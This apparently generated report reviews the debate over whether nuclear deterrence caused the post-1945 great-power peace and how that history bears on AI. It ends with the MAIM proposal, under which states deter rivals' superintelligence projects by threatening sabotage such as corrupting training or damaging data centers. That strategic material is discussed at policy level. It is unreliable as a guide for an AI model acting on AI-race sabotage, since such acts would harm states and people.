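# The Nuclear "Long Peace" and What Deterrence Implies for AI

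## The long peace and how nuclear weapons might have kept it

The long peace is the absence of direct war between the great powers since 1945. The American historian John Lewis Gaddis gave it that name in 1986, during the Cold War, in an essay for the journal *International Security*. He proposed nuclear weapons as one of several causes. Other writers went further and held that the bomb is a main reason the great powers have not fought, a view this report calls the nuclear peace claim. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now treat this history as a precedent, in which a dangerous technology ended up restraining the states that built it. Others ask whether AI could weaken or strengthen today's nuclear deterrence.

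### What has not happened since 1945

Political scientists who count wars mostly use the definitions of the Correlates of War project, an academic data set. Its compilers count fighting between states as a war once it has caused about 1,000 battle deaths. Their list of major powers after 1945 begins with the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, adds China in 1950, and adds Germany and Japan in 1991. In *The Long Peace*, Siverson and Ward (2002) used that list and found ten wars since 1816 with a major power on each side, roughly one every two decades.

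This definition excludes a good deal of violence. Soviet and Chinese troops killed one another on the Ussuri River in 1969, when both countries had nuclear weapons, but the clashes were too small to count. Elsewhere in the world, there were thirty wars and 251 international crises during the Cold War, according to figures from the political scientists Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld cited in an essay at E-International Relations. Gaddis asked in his own essay whether it was "stretching things a bit" to speak of peace, but his subject was the stability of relations among the strongest states.

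The Korean War is a hard case for the claim of a long peace between great powers. Chinese armies entered Korea in October 1950 and fought American, British and French troops there until the armistice of July 1953. Soviet pilots also flew secretly against American ones. If China was already a great power, this was a great-power war, and the long peace starts in 1953. Singer, one of the founders of the Correlates of War project, doubted that China was yet a great power, and limited his analysis to the two superpowers and their European allies. Siverson and Ward object that he was adjusting his criteria to preserve the result. The Chinese security analyst Zhou, in *中国强大,则“长和平”可期* ("If China is strong, a long peace can be expected"), treats the years since the Korean armistice as a separate long peace between China and the United States. China had no nuclear weapons until 1964, so Korea is not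 a counterexample to the idea that two nuclear powers avoid war with each other, but it does show that a state without nuclear weapons was willing to fight one that had them.

How peaceful the Cold War looks depends heavily on whether the Korean War counts as a war between major powers. Siverson and Ward added up the years in which each pair of major powers coexisted and the months each pair spent at war. Between 1816 and 1913 they found 1,476 pair-years and 78 months of war. Between 1947 and 1989 they found 628 pair-years and 99 months of war, all of it in Korea, where China fought three major powers at once. The average pair therefore spent about 1.3 percent of the Cold War fighting, compared with 0.4 percent of the century before the First World War. If Korea is excluded, the Cold War figure is zero.

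How surprising the peace is depends on a similar choice. The political scientist Jack Levy put the probability of 44 years without war among the leading powers at about 0.005, given the record of the previous five centuries. Siverson and Ward looked at pairs instead, and found that 42-year stretches made up about a third of the peaceful experience of major-power pairs. That is a much easier test, since one pair is more likely to stay at peace for 42 years than every pair at once. Their stronger point is that the later period offered fewer chances for war, with an average of 11.8 pairs of major powers a year between 1947 and 2000, compared with 19.9 between 1871 and 1913. This makes the peace look less surprising than Levy's figure suggests. But it has also lasted well past the 42 years they tested, reaching 81 years by 2026, or 73 if the count starts after the Korean War.

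### Deterrence and its vocabulary

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the actor's expected loss exceed its expected gain. Suppose a government would gain G by seizing some territory, and would lose C if a defender retaliated, which it thinks will happen with probability q. It should hold back when q × C is greater than G. Conventional armies can also deter, but nuclear weapons make C so large that a small q is enough. If C is a thousand times G, any q above one in a thousand will deter. This is why an American threat of nuclear retaliation could protect West Berlin even if Soviet leaders only half believed that the United States would risk New York to carry it out. The strategist Bernard Brodie argued in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars and must now be to avert them.

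An attacker has less reason to fear retaliation if it can destroy the defender's weapons on the ground. A disarming first strike, or counterforce strike, is an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. In 1957 the Gaither Committee, a panel advising President Eisenhower, warned that the American retaliatory force might not survive one. The committee wanted a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a first strike and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Missile submarines, which the United States began sending on patrol in 1960, are the standard example because an attacker cannot find them all at once.

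Under mutual assured destruction, or MAD, both sides have a second-strike capability, so neither gains by attacking first. By the 1970s, either superpower could have struck first with everything it had and still lost its main cities within the day. MAD in this sense is a physical situation, and a government can be stuck in it even while disliking it and planning to escape. It could therefore hold even if Soviet leaders never accepted it, which critics have often claimed. The strategist Donald Brennan, for example, complained in 1978 that he could find nobody in Moscow who worried about upsetting the balance in the Soviet Union's favor. By the end of the Cold War, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order*, mutual deterrence had become deeply embedded in relations between the two countries.

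Safety from all-out nuclear war can also make smaller wars between nuclear states more likely, since each side trusts the other not to escalate. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. By the following spring Pakistani troops had crossed into the Indian-held district of Kargil, and the war that followed killed hundreds of soldiers on each side without spreading. The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote that the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had shown how many American interests MAD "could not protect".

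A decisive advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. Some strategists think AI could provide one. The American monopoly on the bomb from 1945 to 1949 fell far short of this, since the Soviet Union still tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

### Gaddis's seven elements of stability

Gaddis wrote in 1986 that the Cold War had brought "the longest period of stability in relations among the great powers" of the century (quoted in International Policy Digest). He said the postwar nations had "lucked into" their system of international relations (quoted in Foreign Affairs). He attributed the stability partly to the structure of that system and partly to how the superpowers chose to behave in it.

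The structural half of the explanation starts with there being only two superpowers, which Gaddis thought tends to make both cautious. The international relations theorist John Mearsheimer later gave the simplest reason, that two major powers form only one pair that can go to war. The American and Soviet economies also had little to do with each other. Gaddis called this "probably fortunate" because it left the two countries with less to quarrel about, contrary to the common view that trade brings peace. He also looked at domestic influences. Some historians had argued that the Soviet regime needed a foreign enemy to justify itself, and others that American capitalism needed ever more foreign markets. Gaddis judged that neither pressure had pushed its government into risking a war.

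Among the behavioral explanations for the long peace, nuclear weapons come first. Gaddis argued that wars have usually begun in optimism, and that the bomb made optimism hard to sustain because it forced leaders every day "to confront the reality of what war is really like". Reconnaissance satellites also helped by letting each side count the other's missiles with a precision no earlier rivals had, which made surprise attacks harder to prepare and false alarms about the enemy's strength easier to correct. The United States had Thor missiles that could destroy satellites and the Soviet Union had "killer" satellites, but each let the other's spacecraft pass overhead.

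Ideology also softened. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev came to believe that world revolution was better pursued within the existing international order than by trying to overthrow it, and Gaddis doubted that the peace could have lasted without this change. Finally, the superpowers followed tacit rules. They respected each other's spheres of influence, avoided direct military confrontation, and kept nuclear weapons as a last resort. They also tolerated odd but predictable arrangements, such as a divided Berlin, and did not try to topple each other's leaders.

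So nuclear weapons are one of seven causes, but the seven are not independent. Gaddis traced Khrushchev's change of mind to nuclear weapons, and one of the tacit rules is about them. The 1986 essay therefore contains some support for giving nuclear weapons most of the credit, though Gaddis did not make that argument.

### The nuclear peace claim, premise by premise

Others did put it that way. The defense analyst Edward Luttwak wrote in 1983 that "rational minds" had extracted a durable peace from the terror of nuclear weapons. In the same year Robert Art and Kenneth Waltz called the probability of war between the two blocs "practically nil", and gave as the reason each side's military preparations together with the fear of escalation to nuclear war. Spelled out, the claim needs four premises:

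1. Leaders foresaw what a great-power war would cost.
2. Neither side could escape retaliation.
3. This foresight changed what leaders decided.
4. Without it, a great-power war was likely.

Gaddis argues directly for the first, and the evidence is good. President Truman said the bomb was not a military weapon because it was used "to wipe out women and children and unarmed people". He kept the arsenal under civilian control so that no "dashing young lieutenant colonel" could decide when to drop a bomb. Eisenhower talked in public as if the bomb were just another weapon, but Gaddis found that he departed from Truman's policy mainly in appearances.

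Mutual deterrence existed only in the later Cold War, when neither side could escape retaliation. The E-International Relations essay, citing a historian named Woods, dates the first Soviet bomb test to 1949, the Soviet ability to deliver a bomb to the United States to 1957, and parity to about 1970. The Communist coup in Czechoslovakia, the Berlin blockade and the Korean War all came before 1957, and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow considers those years the tensest of the Cold War. Gaddis accepts the point, writing that for a decade or more the United States could have used nuclear weapons "with impunity" but never did. Mutual deterrence cannot explain that restraint, so he gives other reasons: the bomb was less useful on the battlefield than its destructive power suggested, Truman recoiled from it, and Eisenhower worried about allies who expected to be the battleground. For the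 early years, only a one-sided version of the deterrence claim remains, that the American bomb held back the Soviet army. Winston Churchill made that claim in 1950, when he declared that nothing else preserved Europe from an overwhelming attack.

Whether foresight changed decisions is harder to establish, because that requires evidence of what leaders would otherwise have done. Gaddis cites Khrushchev's revised doctrine, which is a plausible example, though a Soviet leader who remembered the German invasion of 1941 had other reasons for caution. The most common example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Robert McNamara, then the American defense secretary, believed that American nuclear strength was the only reason Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba. But that dispute was about nuclear missiles, so it is weak evidence on whether nuclear weapons prevented wars that would have started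 over something else.

Gaddis assumes that war would have been likely without the bomb. He had reasons to find peace surprising, including two world wars in thirty years and a bitter ideological rivalry, but he did not try to work out how a Cold War without nuclear weapons would have gone. His own list makes the assumption harder to hold, because if a two-power structure and separate economies favor peace by themselves, a world without the bomb would have had those advantages too. The political scientist Mueller rejects the assumption outright in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988).

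How much nuclear weapons contributed to the peace depends on how likely great-power war would have been without them. Suppose, for illustration, that they removed the danger of such a war entirely. If the chance of one between 1945 and 1989 would otherwise have been 80 percent, they prevented a war in four out of five possible histories. If it would have been 10 percent, the peace would have held without them in nine out of ten. The first three premises could all be true in either case.

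### Gaddis since 1986

Gaddis later leaned further toward crediting nuclear weapons with the peace. In a 1991 essay he accepted the theory that a dominant power keeps order in the world, but only insofar as it reinforced "theories of nuclear peace and bipolarity". A year later he published a chapter titled "The Essential Relevance of Nuclear Weapons", a reversal of Mueller's title.

Gaddis gave the plainest version of this argument in an interview with the Hoover Institution in September 2025. Asked who started the Cold War, he said that the imbalance of power in 1945 made a rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union almost certain, and that most observers expected it to end in a hot war, as earlier rivalries had. He then added, unprompted, that what made the difference this time "was simply the atomic bomb". He said the bomb put a new obstacle in the way of escalation and gave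 both sides a motive for managing their conflict that the powers of 1914 and 1939 had lacked. In 1986 he had treated habits of restraint as an element of stability separate from nuclear weapons, but in the interview he described them as one of the bomb's effects.

Gaddis's view has shifted, at least in emphasis. The setting may explain some of the difference, since the interviewer had asked for a rapid survey of the whole Cold War, which left no room for seven causes. Gaddis still gave the leaders on both sides some credit, saying they "did not manage it all that badly". But he also spoke of the lives saved because there was no third world war, which assumes that there would otherwise have been one. The only support he offered was that observers at the time had expected one, and people who had just lived through two world wars had good reason to expect a third, whether or not it was likely.

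## Whether the peace depended on nuclear weapons

### Mueller's case that the bomb was unnecessary

Mueller argued in 1988 that a third world war would probably not have happened even without nuclear weapons, because the superpowers had other reasons to avoid fighting. One was the memory of the Second World War, which had killed about 50 million people, nearly all of them with conventional weapons. Mueller thought memories of the First World War had not prevented the Second because Germany, Italy and Japan wanted territory enough to fight for it. After 1945 only the United States and the Soviet Union could have started a world war, and both were fairly content with what they had. Mueller suggested that even Hitler might have been satisfied with Stalin's empire, apart from the division of Germany.

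Soviet ideology also favored caution. Soviet leaders hoped communism would spread, but relied on subversion, local uprisings and civil wars, where nuclear weapons make little difference.

Mueller put the most weight on fear of escalation. The governments that started the two world wars had expected to avoid a long war of attrition, and he thought nobody could expect that of a war with the United States after 1945. American industrial production had grown by 15 percent a year during the war, and the country ended it with over $90 billion in surplus war goods, about one and a half times federal spending in 1946. Soviet leaders knew this capacity firsthand because the United States had sent them 409,526 trucks, 12,161 combat vehicles, 1,966 locomotives, 16 million pairs of boots and more than half a pound of food a day for every Soviet soldier. Mueller argued that if the Soviet army had overrun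 Western Europe, it would have been in Japan's position after Pearl Harbor, with much new territory and no way to stop American factories.

Mueller read the Korean War the same way. Stalin at least acquiesced in North Korea's attack in 1950, so the United States' vast lead in nuclear weapons had not deterred him. The American response then showed him how easily a limited probe could escalate, and neither he nor his successors tried another. Nuclear war would be worse than a repeat of 1939–45, just as a jump from the 50th floor is more frightening than one from the 5th. But people who want to live avoid both jumps, and Mueller doubted that the difference between the wars mattered to anyone deciding whether to fight.

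In the second half of the article, Mueller argued more broadly that developed countries were already abandoning major war, much as they had abandoned dueling. The Netherlands dropped out of great-power warfare in 1713 and Sweden in 1721. Many educated Europeans thought war healthy or noble before 1914, but very few did after 1918. Mueller found almost no wars among the 48 richest countries between 1945 and 1988, and nuclear weapons can hardly explain why Spain and Italy had not fought each other. He allowed that the bomb might be useful insurance against another Hitler.

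Thirty years later, *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (Mueller, 2018) added evidence from Eastern archives. The historian Vojtech Mastny had concluded from the documents that all the Warsaw Pact's war scenarios began with a NATO attack. This is some evidence that the Soviet Union was cautious, but it is not conclusive, because military planners often assume that the other side will start the war, and these planners already faced a nuclear-armed NATO. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has since weakened the claim that war is dying out in the developed world. It weakens the narrower claim about great powers less, since the NATO countries that armed Ukraine kept their own troops out.

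### Jervis's reply

Jervis answered Mueller in the same issue of *International Security* with *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*. He accepted that conventional war could be terrible enough to deter, but argued that nuclear war would be more destructive, would not spare the winner, and would happen faster.

He thought the comparison with the 5th floor was misleading about the scale of destruction. The Second World War destroyed the governments that began it, but most Germans, Italians and Japanese survived, and many later prospered. It was unclear whether any functioning societies would remain after a nuclear war.

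Soviet leaders could reasonably have thought their victory in World War II worth its enormous losses, because it saved them from conquest and left them far more powerful than before. In a conventional war, at least one side can hope for such a result. An all-out nuclear war between countries with a second-strike capability would leave both worse off than if they had made whatever concessions would have avoided it.

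Jervis also questioned Mueller's assumption that a conventional war would have to be long. Germany won quickly in 1939–40, and so did Israel in 1967. For many years most American officials believed that the Soviet Union could take Western Europe without heavy losses. If it had, the United States might have made peace instead of fighting its way back across the Atlantic. Without nuclear weapons, each side would have kept looking for a new tactic or weapon that promised a short war, and over several decades one side might have thought it had succeeded.

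Speed matters because governments fighting a slow, conventional war have time to negotiate when the losses become intolerable, even if they often fail to. A nuclear war might be over in hours, and it might start without anyone choosing it. The economist Thomas Schelling called a threat that carries this risk of accidental war "the threat that leaves something to chance". When a navigational error took an American U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy remarked that there was always somebody "who doesn't get the word".

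The two men disagreed about less than their papers' titles suggest. Jervis thought the Soviet Union was basically satisfied, that Hitler had been exceptional, and that modern economies had reduced the gains from conquest. He still worried that satisfied states could fight, because the measures one state takes for its own safety may threaten another.

### What each side must assume

Mueller has to assume that without nuclear weapons, no leader in Washington or Moscow would have believed an easy victory was possible and acted on that belief during forty years of crises, while Jervis has to assume there was a serious chance of this. Jervis's own view that the Soviet Union was satisfied implies a smaller chance, but his examples of quick victories are good evidence that leaders sometimes believe such plans will work, and Mueller has no strong answer to them.

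Observation cannot settle whether the peace depended on nuclear weapons, because there was no Cold War without them for comparison. A crisis that ended without war fits either explanation. For example, Khrushchev may have withdrawn his missiles from Cuba because he feared nuclear war or because he remembered World War II, and Mueller cites evidence that both were on his mind.

Removing nuclear weapons from the Cold War would also remove some of its crises. The historian Francis Gavin, in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, points out that there could have been no Cuban missile crisis without nuclear missiles. He thinks the Berlin crises of 1958–61 also had a nuclear cause, if Khrushchev provoked them out of anger at American moves to arm West German forces with nuclear weapons. A Cold War without the bomb might therefore have had weaker restraints but also fewer crises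 that required them.

### How surprising is the length of the peace?

Statistics can at least show whether the peace is long enough to need a special explanation. Siverson and Ward's finding that 42-year stretches of peace are common rests on 881 such stretches among 2,660 peaceful pair-years between 1816 and 2000. If the Korean War counts as breaking the peace, the Cold War peace is shorter and the share rises from a third to 43 percent. But the stretches overlap, so the sample is much smaller than it looks. The single peace between Britain and France from 1816 to 1940 supplies 84 of the 881.

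A simpler calculation treats great-power wars as random events. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose such wars arrive independently of one another, on average once every T years. The chance of none in t years is then e^(−t/T), which gives:

| Average gap between wars | 41 quiet years (1945–1986) | 81 quiet years (1945–2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 44% | 20% |
| 25 years | 19% | 4% |

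When Gaddis wrote in 1986, the peace could easily have been an ordinary lull. That is harder to believe in 2026, at least if such wars used to come every 25 years.

The value of T depends on which wars and years are counted. Siverson and Ward's ten major-power wars came about once every 18 years. Their list includes Korea, so the quiet period since then is 73 years, which has about a 2 percent chance at that rate. If only the two world wars count, the average gap for the 130 years after 1815 is 65 years, and the chance of 81 quiet years is about 29 percent. Levy's figure of 0.005 for 44 years implies a war about every eight years, because he included earlier centuries in which great powers fought far more often.

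Wars may not arrive at a constant rate either. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* examined conflicts between states from 1816 to 2014 and found that the gaps between conflicts follow a power law, a distribution in which very long gaps are more common than the formula above implies. If great-power wars behave the same way, a long peace is less surprising than the table suggests.

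*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), by the computer scientist Aaron Clauset, estimates how long the peace would have to last before it was evidence that something had changed. Clauset simulated many histories using Lewis Fry Richardson's model, in which the rate of new wars and the mix of small and large ones never change. He then compared them with the real record since 1945, extended at the same pace beyond 2003. The postwar pattern would have to continue for another 100 years to be distinguishable from chance. This result covers wars between all states, so it does not directly test peace among the great powers. It also does not show that nothing changed in 1945, because large wars are so rare that even a real fall in their frequency would take generations to detect.

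Other writers draw stronger conclusions from the same kind of evidence. Clare (2022), in *How likely is World War III*, notes that a constant-risk model by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller gives only a 21 percent chance of going so long without a major war, and he considers that surprising in itself. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that constant risk is as likely as a theory on which major war has become practically impossible. The second theory makes the observed peace almost certain, so the reader should now favor it by nearly five to one. That is moderate evidence for some change since 1945.

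A low figure in the table is evidence against a constant risk of war, but it doesn't show why the risk changed. Nuclear deterrence, horror at the memory of the world wars and the declining profits of conquest would each have produced the same 81 years of peace.

### Comparing pairs of states

Political scientists have tried to isolate the effect of nuclear weapons by comparing states that have them with states that do not. The unit of analysis is usually a pair of countries in a given year. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) found that war was more likely when only one country in a pair had nuclear weapons, and estimated that it was some 2.7 million times less likely when both did.

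It was also wrong. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller repeated the analysis and traced the size of the effect to a computational error (*A replicated study on nuclear proliferation*, 2013). Using better methods, they found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to go to war than other pairs, and no more or less prone to smaller clashes (*Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, 2015). This removes a striking piece of support for the nuclear peace claim, but it does not show that the effect is zero, because there are few nuclear pairs and wars are rare.

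A deeper problem is choosing which pairs of states to compare. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here*, counted 44 nuclear pairs between 1954 and 2010, against 13,813 pairs in which neither state had the bomb. The nuclear pairs had far more conflict on average, but states with dangerous enemies are the most likely to build the bomb, so the difference doesn't show that the bomb caused the conflict. Most of the other pairs had nothing to fight about, yet a pooled analysis gives Botswana and Costa Rica the same weight as India and Pakistan.

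Bailo and Goldsmith tried to build a better comparison with a method called synthetic control. For each rivalry in which both sides acquired nuclear weapons, they combined other pairs of states, weighted so that the group closely matched the rivalry's earlier record of conflict. They then checked whether the rivals fought more afterwards than this weighted group did. India and Pakistan fought more after 1990, which fits the stability-instability paradox, but China and India did not, and neither did North Korea and the United States, though the North Korean data cover only a few years.

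Later studies have not produced a consensus. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden* (Suh, 2023) reanalyzed Bell and Miller's data and found that other states were less likely to start military disputes with nuclear-armed ones. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) added indirect conflicts to the usual data and found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to engage in them. Together these results suggest that nuclear weapons give their owners some protection and shift some of their disputes into indirect conflicts, but the results are too mixed to show that the weapons prevented a third world war.

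### Kargil and May 2025

India and Pakistan are not usually listed as major powers, so fighting between them cannot end the long peace. But they are a good test of whether nuclear weapons prevent war. The Kargil war of 1999 killed more than 1,000 people, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program count that Bailo and Goldsmith cite. That is enough deaths to make it a war by the ordinary definition, so nuclear states do sometimes fight one another.

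Nuclear weapons might still have kept the Kargil war small. India fought to recover its own side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and did not send its army across. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly attributes this restraint mainly to Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. But V. P. Malik, India's army chief at the time, said the government held back because it wanted international support for its position, and another political scientist, S. Paul Kapur, takes that explanation seriously. Bailo and Goldsmith conclude that the available evidence cannot settle the disagreement.

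India was less restrained in May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir, India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan, including some in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province, which India had not attacked since the 1971 war. The two sides then exchanged air, missile and drone strikes, and India hit Pakistani air bases before a ceasefire on the fourth day. Far fewer than 1,000 people died.

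Fear of nuclear escalation can encourage this kind of fighting as well as limit it. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models a conventional war that might turn nuclear by accident. The danger grows the longer the war lasts, so each side has a reason to finish quickly. In the model, fighting ends by conventional means at a rate of α/(p(1−p)), where p is the defender's chance of winning and α sets the general pace. The rate is 4α in an even contest (p = 0.5) and about 11α when p is 0.9, so the more lopsided war ends nearly three times as fast. The model therefore predicts that nuclear states will fight less often but sometimes hit harder when they do. Schram uses this to explain India's forceful conduct in Kashmir in 2019, and the short, intense fighting of 2025 looks similar. But India described its opening strikes as non-escalatory, and a government with limited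 aims might have stopped after four days even if its opponent had no nuclear weapons.

### The argument from luck

The peace may have been partly luck, although deterrence and Mueller's alternatives both treat it as likely given leaders' interests. On October 27, 1962, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to surface near Cuba. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to later accounts by crew members, the captain had lost contact with Moscow, thought that war might have begun, and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. He then calmed down, perhaps because a senior officer aboard, Vasily Arkhipov, persuaded him to.

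The Able Archer exercise of November 1983 is a less clear case. NATO staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in Eastern Europe on alert. Historians still disagree about whether leaders in Moscow seriously feared an attack.

Mueller thinks such fears are exaggerated. He wrote in 2018 that none of the predicted disasters had happened, so either "we are the luckiest people in history" or people had overstated the risks. In the same issue of *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald compared relying on this record to playing Russian roulette.

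If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year since 1945, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would still be about 44 percent. At 3 percent a year, it would be about 8 percent. The absence of nuclear war is therefore decent evidence against a very high annual risk, but very weak evidence against a risk of 1 percent, which most people would still consider alarming.

The near misses also complicate the claim that nuclear weapons kept the peace. The weapons may have made leaders much less willing to start a war while creating new ways for one to start by accident. They could still have made war less likely overall, but the wars that remained possible were far more destructive.

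Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous*, writes that "we don't really know why we have never had a thermonuclear war". He compares the problem with explaining the First World War. Historians still disagree about what caused that war, even though it happened and left millions of pages of documents. Jervis also came to sound more cautious. He later said of nuclear weapons that "their impact on world politics is hard to discern", in a remark quoted by ISSF, an online forum for security scholars.

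## How the long peace is used as a guide to AI

Many people who work on AI know nuclear history through *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, by the historian Richard Rhodes. In a 2023 interview, *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him that AI researchers recognized their own field in the book and must picture themselves at about page 400. Rhodes had not known this. In that interview and another the same year, he talked at length about how the bomb had changed war, and briefly about AI.

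### Rhodes's evidence for a nuclear peace

In *Richard Rhodes — The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, Joseph Walker asked Rhodes whether the long peace was a nuclear peace. "I don't know what else you'd call it," Rhodes said. He knew that some historians disagreed but did not see how they could.

Rhodes's main evidence is the number of people killed in wars. He told Patel that the annual toll rose almost exponentially from the eighteenth century to 1943, when 15 million people died, including victims of the Holocaust. It then fell to one or two million a year and stayed there. He could find nothing else that explained the change as well as nuclear deterrence.

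These figures are rough. Researchers who count only battle deaths get much lower totals, under 100,000 in most years of the 2000s, so Rhodes is presumably including deaths from hunger, disease and massacre. The larger problem is that deaths fall at the end of any world war, with or without a new weapon, and most war deaths since 1945 have come in civil wars, where nuclear threats have little influence. The absence of a second peak like 1943 still needs explaining, but that absence is the long peace itself, and Mueller's explanation, that the superpowers had enough other reasons to avoid a world war, fits it as well as Rhodes's does.

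Rhodes's account of the late 1940s also makes the early bomb look less important. He described the American arsenal then as a few handmade, partly assembled weapons. The B-29 bombers the United States sent to England during the Berlin blockade could not carry them, so the move was "a big bluff". He also told Walker about an American official who flew over Japan just after the war and thought Hiroshima and Nagasaki looked much like firebombed Tokyo. The official concluded that the bomb simply let one plane do the work of 400. A bluff can deter, but American officials who shared this view of the bomb had little reason to see nuclear war as a new kind of danger.

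Rhodes also pointed to wars that the superpowers lost. The United States could have dropped hydrogen bombs on North Vietnam, and the Soviet Union could have done the same in Afghanistan. Both accepted defeat instead, which Rhodes attributed to the other nuclear powers backing their opponents. He called this "deterrence squared". These cases are reasonable evidence that leaders feared escalation, but that fear mainly explains why they did not use nuclear weapons on weaker enemies. The decision not to invade North Vietnam is more relevant to great-power war, since an invasion might have brought in China. But American leaders had a non-nuclear reason for caution there, because they remembered China's intervention in Korea.

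### Bohr's paradox

Rhodes took much of his thinking from Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who visited the bomb's designers at Los Alamos during the war. Bohr had argued that quantum physics needs pairs of "complementary" descriptions, such as wave and particle, that seem to exclude each other. He saw the bomb in a similar way, as a weapon that could destroy civilization and for that reason might end large-scale war.

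If the peace depends on the danger, it lasts only as long as nothing goes wrong. Rhodes told Walker that the world had escaped some 13 possible nuclear exchanges during the Cold War through luck and the courage of individual officers, and that every machine eventually fails. He was also alarmed that Pakistan in 1999, and later Russia in Ukraine, had used nuclear weapons as cover for conventional war. He thought China's nuclear buildup would make the balance much less stable by adding a third main rival.

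Rhodes therefore wanted to keep deterrence but dismantle the weapons. Governments would first take the warheads off their missiles and store them nearby, then move them farther away, with inspectors checking every step. A missile that now takes 30 minutes to reach its target would take three hours, and eventually six months. By then no country would have a usable bomb, but all would know how to build one. Rhodes called this deterrence "with only the knowledge". If one country cheated, the others would have time to try diplomacy, then conventional war, and finally rearmament.

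The idea comes from the Acheson–Lilienthal plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped write. Patel objected that a cheater might finish its bomb while everyone else was still negotiating. Rhodes replied that the others would already have their own nuclear industries, and that detection is far better now than in 1946. Rhodes's reply weakens the objection, but a lead of even a few weeks could matter a great deal if nobody else had bombs.

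According to Rhodes, Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented a revised plan to the United Nations, asked Oppenheimer what army would stop a country that cheated. Oppenheimer thought it was enough that building a bomb would count as an act of war, leaving other countries free to respond. Writers on AI have since returned to this question of enforcement.

### What Rhodes said about AI

While explaining Bohr's paradox to Patel, Rhodes said he had been thinking "over and over again" about Patel's question about AI and how it fitted the bomb's history of unintended consequences. Every country that worked on the bomb had hoped it would give them power above all others, but "what it did was put a limit to national power", because large wars became too dangerous to fight.

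Rhodes did not say that AI will restrain the states that build it too, though a listener could easily conclude this. He told Patel that AI would be "at least as transformative as nuclear weapons and nuclear energy", and that governments should surround it with laws, as they had done with some success for nuclear weapons. He was more relaxed with Walker, comparing the alarm about AI to earlier panics over novels, films, comic books and television, and expecting it to settle down. He worried more about a world in which people could no longer tell truth from lies. He also told Walker that people had expected the telegraph, the telephone and the railroads to bring world peace, and that it "never works that way".

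The bomb limited national power for reasons that may not apply to AI. There was no good defense against it, and a country did not need as many bombs as its rival. Rhodes mentioned a theory, which he credited to the British physicist Patrick Blackett, that being able to destroy an enemy's top five cities is enough to deter it. A country could therefore be far behind in the arms race and still be safe from attack. AI would have a similar effect only if a country with weaker AI could still do unacceptable damage to the leading country. If the leading country could instead use its AI to disarm all the others, AI would remove the limit that the bomb created.

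### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

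The argument begins with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might develop new weapons fast enough to gain a decisive advantage, even over nuclear-armed rivals. If it lost control of the AI, those rivals would also be in danger. They therefore have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds, which they could do by secretly corrupting the AI's training or physically damaging the data centers where it runs. A government that expects this should realize that its attempt would fail, and so not try. Nuclear deterrence would continue alongside MAIM.

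How frightened rivals are should depend on how far behind they expect to fall. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that reaching superintelligence a week before its rivals would not automatically make the United States dominant. If Chinese AI stayed nearly as good as American AI, China would probably remain a great power. But Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja think a small lead could grow quickly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better ones.

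Although the name echoes mutual assured destruction, the two kinds of deterrence work differently:

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act to prevent | Nuclear attack | Developing dominant AI |
| Threat | Destruction of the attacker's society | Sabotage of the AI project |
| Timing | After an attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Trigger | Missile launches and explosions | Research progress, much of it secret |
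| After a first move | Surviving forces can still retaliate | A state that finishes first might block any sabotage |

Nuclear deterrence and MAIM differ most in the act each is meant to prevent. Deterrence discouraged governments from using the bomb, but did not stop them from building it. By Rhodes's count, the superpowers built 70,000 nuclear weapons between them. MAIM is supposed to stop governments from getting the dangerous technology, which makes it closer to preventing proliferation.

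Governments also have less experience with the danger of AI than with that of nuclear weapons. Leaders had seen photographs of Hiroshima. One weapons scientist told Rhodes he wished the world's leaders could watch a nuclear test every five years. Nobody has seen what a superintelligence controlled by one state would do, so a government has to act on a forecast that its rival may not share.

### Would the threat of sabotage work?

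*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was an early critique by researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization. The second author is Karl Mueller, not the John Mueller who disputed the nuclear peace claim. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to them and other critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

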